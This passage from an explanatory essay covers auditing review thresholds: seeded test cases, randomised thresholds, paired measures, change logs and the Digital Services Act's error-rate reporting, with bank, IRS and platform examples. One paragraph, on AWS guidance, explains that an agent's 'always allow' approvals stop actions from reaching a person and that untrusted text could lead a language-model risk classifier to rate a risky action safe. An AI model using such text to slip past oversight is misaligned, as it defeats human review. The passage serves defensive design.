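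Seeded cases measure performance only on the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. A bank could plant a hundred examples of split cash deposits, detect every one, and still not know how well it detects a new scheme that uses gift cards. The measured escalation rate also has a margin of error. If the rule escalates 83 of 100 planted cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 89%.

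Test cases are easy to game if anyone can recognise them. Planted accounts may stand out because they all date from the same week, or a vendor may train its model on last year's set. The operator needs to replace the cases regularly and keep them secret from the team whose work they test. It also has to remove them before they lead to real action, so that a bank, for example, doesn't send the government a suspicious activity report about an invented customer.

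### Randomised thresholds

An operator could draw a new threshold for each case, with every value from 60 to 80 equally likely, instead of fixing it at 70. A case that scores 75 would then have a 75% chance of review, and one that scores 62 would have a 10% chance. If cases are spread evenly over that range, the number of reviews stays about the same.

The operator knows each case's chance of selection, so it can use the weighted estimate for everything above 60. It can also measure what review achieves, because chance alone decides which of the cases that score 68, for example, go to a person. If customers later dispute 4% of the unreviewed payments at that score and 1% of the reviewed ones, review lowered the dispute rate by three percentage points, apart from sampling error.

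Randomising the threshold also removes the obvious place for subjects to stop. In the earlier model, avoiding a review that was otherwise certain was worth $450. With the random threshold, each point a subject drops reduces the chance of review by five percentage points, which is worth $22.50. Because each further point costs more to disguise than the last, most subjects in the range do best by dropping about three points, whereas some dropped ten under the fixed threshold.

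Randomising means the operator sometimes reviews a case that scores 62 and lets through one that scores 78. A bank might find it hard to explain to a regulator why a suspicious account escaped review by chance. It could avoid this by reviewing every case above 70 and randomising only below that score, but it would then need more reviewers. Customers might also object that two people with the same score can be treated differently.

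A subject can try to game the draw by making many attempts until one is lucky. The operator should draw once for each account, not for each payment, although that won't stop a group with fifty accounts. A dishonest operator could also redraw until an expensive case was left out. The nearest evidence for the method is Henderson and colleagues' replay of old audits, so for live escalation rules it is still largely a proposal.

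### Measures in pairs

Any single measure can improve while the results get worse. GAO reports that the main performance measure for the IRS's refundable credits system was the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that don't alter the tax. Suppose one way of choosing returns leads to 100 audits, of which 90 recover $400 each, and another leads to 100 audits, of which 50 recover $5,000 each. The first has the better no-change rate, 10% compared with 50%, but brings in $36,000 compared with $250,000. Measuring audit revenue would reveal this difference, and the IRS used that measure to judge a pilot of a new scoring model.

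Two measures make a useful pair if the easy way to improve one makes the other worse. Raising a risk threshold usually improves yield, so an operator should report yield alongside an estimate of missed cases from a random sample. In the example of 10,000 cases, a manager who raised the threshold to 85 would then have to report more missed cases along with the better yield.

The two figures take little extra work to produce once the random sample exists, but both depend on the same reviewers. If the operator tells them to count only the most blatant cases as harmful, the estimate of missed cases falls even though nothing has improved. The yield also falls, which could reveal the change, but the operator can hide that by raising the threshold at the same time. Somebody outside the review team should relabel a sample of decisions under the old definition.

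### Who sets the threshold, and who pays for review

All these methods work only if the operator wants to know the answer. U.S. Bank had a good test and stopped it, so who controls a test matters as much as its statistics. An operator can reduce the conflict of interest by not letting the manager whose budget pays for reviewers set the threshold. A risk team could set it instead, based on the costs of reviews and errors. The review manager would then have to ask for more staff or report a backlog, which would at least be visible.

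The IRS separates some of this work. Its research division designs the random sample and another division carries out the audits. But GAO found that the researchers didn't tell the audit division where its auditors seemed to be missing unreported income, which takes the separation too far. Officials there had never heard of the adjustment that implied their auditors missed nearly half of that income. Separation inside an organisation also gives little protection against its head. Johnson argues that the researchers need enough professional independence to publish on schedule.

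A log of changes helps outsiders reconstruct what happened. In its guidance for developers of AI agents, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends recording every oversight decision with the reviewer, the reason and the time (*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*). This is a vendor's recommendation and comes with no evidence about results.

Such a log would also leave out a threshold that rises because reviewers handle a fixed number of cases, as at U.S. Bank. An operator should therefore log the lowest score that reached a reviewer each day, along with every change to the model, the alert limits and the rules for excluding cases.

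An AI agent's escalation rule also changes when a user clicks "always allow", because later actions like the approved one no longer reach a person. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises developers to limit each such permission to a specific command or resource and make it revocable. It also warns against letting a language model classify an action's risk if that model has read the same untrusted text as the agent, because the text could cause it to classify a risky action as safe. Fixed rules should determine the final classification.

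The same guidance suggests reviewing the figures periodically and adjusting thresholds when reviewers show signs of fatigue. This is sensible, but an operator who wants to review less can also use fatigue as an excuse. Before anyone approves a change, the log should record what was found in a sample of the cases that would no longer be reviewed.

Independent validation can catch what insiders overlook or prefer not to mention, if the validator checks the rule thoroughly. Bank rules already require it. GAO plays a similar role for the IRS, and in a 2024 review it found that the agency hadn't finished documenting the models that now help choose its random audits. Without that documentation, an outsider would struggle to check whether each return had the chance of selection that the estimate assumes.

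### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

Mandatory public reports allow scrutiny by people who don't save money when fewer decisions are reviewed. Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except the smallest, to report publicly on their moderation at least once a year. The report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated systems they use. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official language, so that poor results in one language aren't hidden in an average.

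A legal duty to publish an error rate doesn't show that the rate is accurate or that publishing it reduces errors. The Act doesn't specify how to calculate the rate. Suppose software removes 10,000 posts, 600 users appeal and the platform restores 200 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 2%, although many people whose posts were wrongly removed may never have appealed. It could halve the rate by making appeals harder to find. Harmful posts that the software left up wouldn't count towards the rate.

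The largest platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor can demand data that outsiders can't see, but it depends on the platform for its fee.

A platform could estimate its error rate better by reviewing random samples of both removed posts and posts left up, in each of the EU's 24 official languages. If about a tenth of removals are wrong, 300 removed posts per language would be enough to estimate that share to within about three percentage points. Posts left up need a larger sample because violations are rare. To show that fewer than one in a thousand breaks the rules, moderators would need to review about 3,000 posts in each language and find no violations. The total is roughly 79,000 reviews. If a moderator can check 100 posts a day carefully, a platform would need the equivalent of about six full-time moderators to produce these figures every six months.
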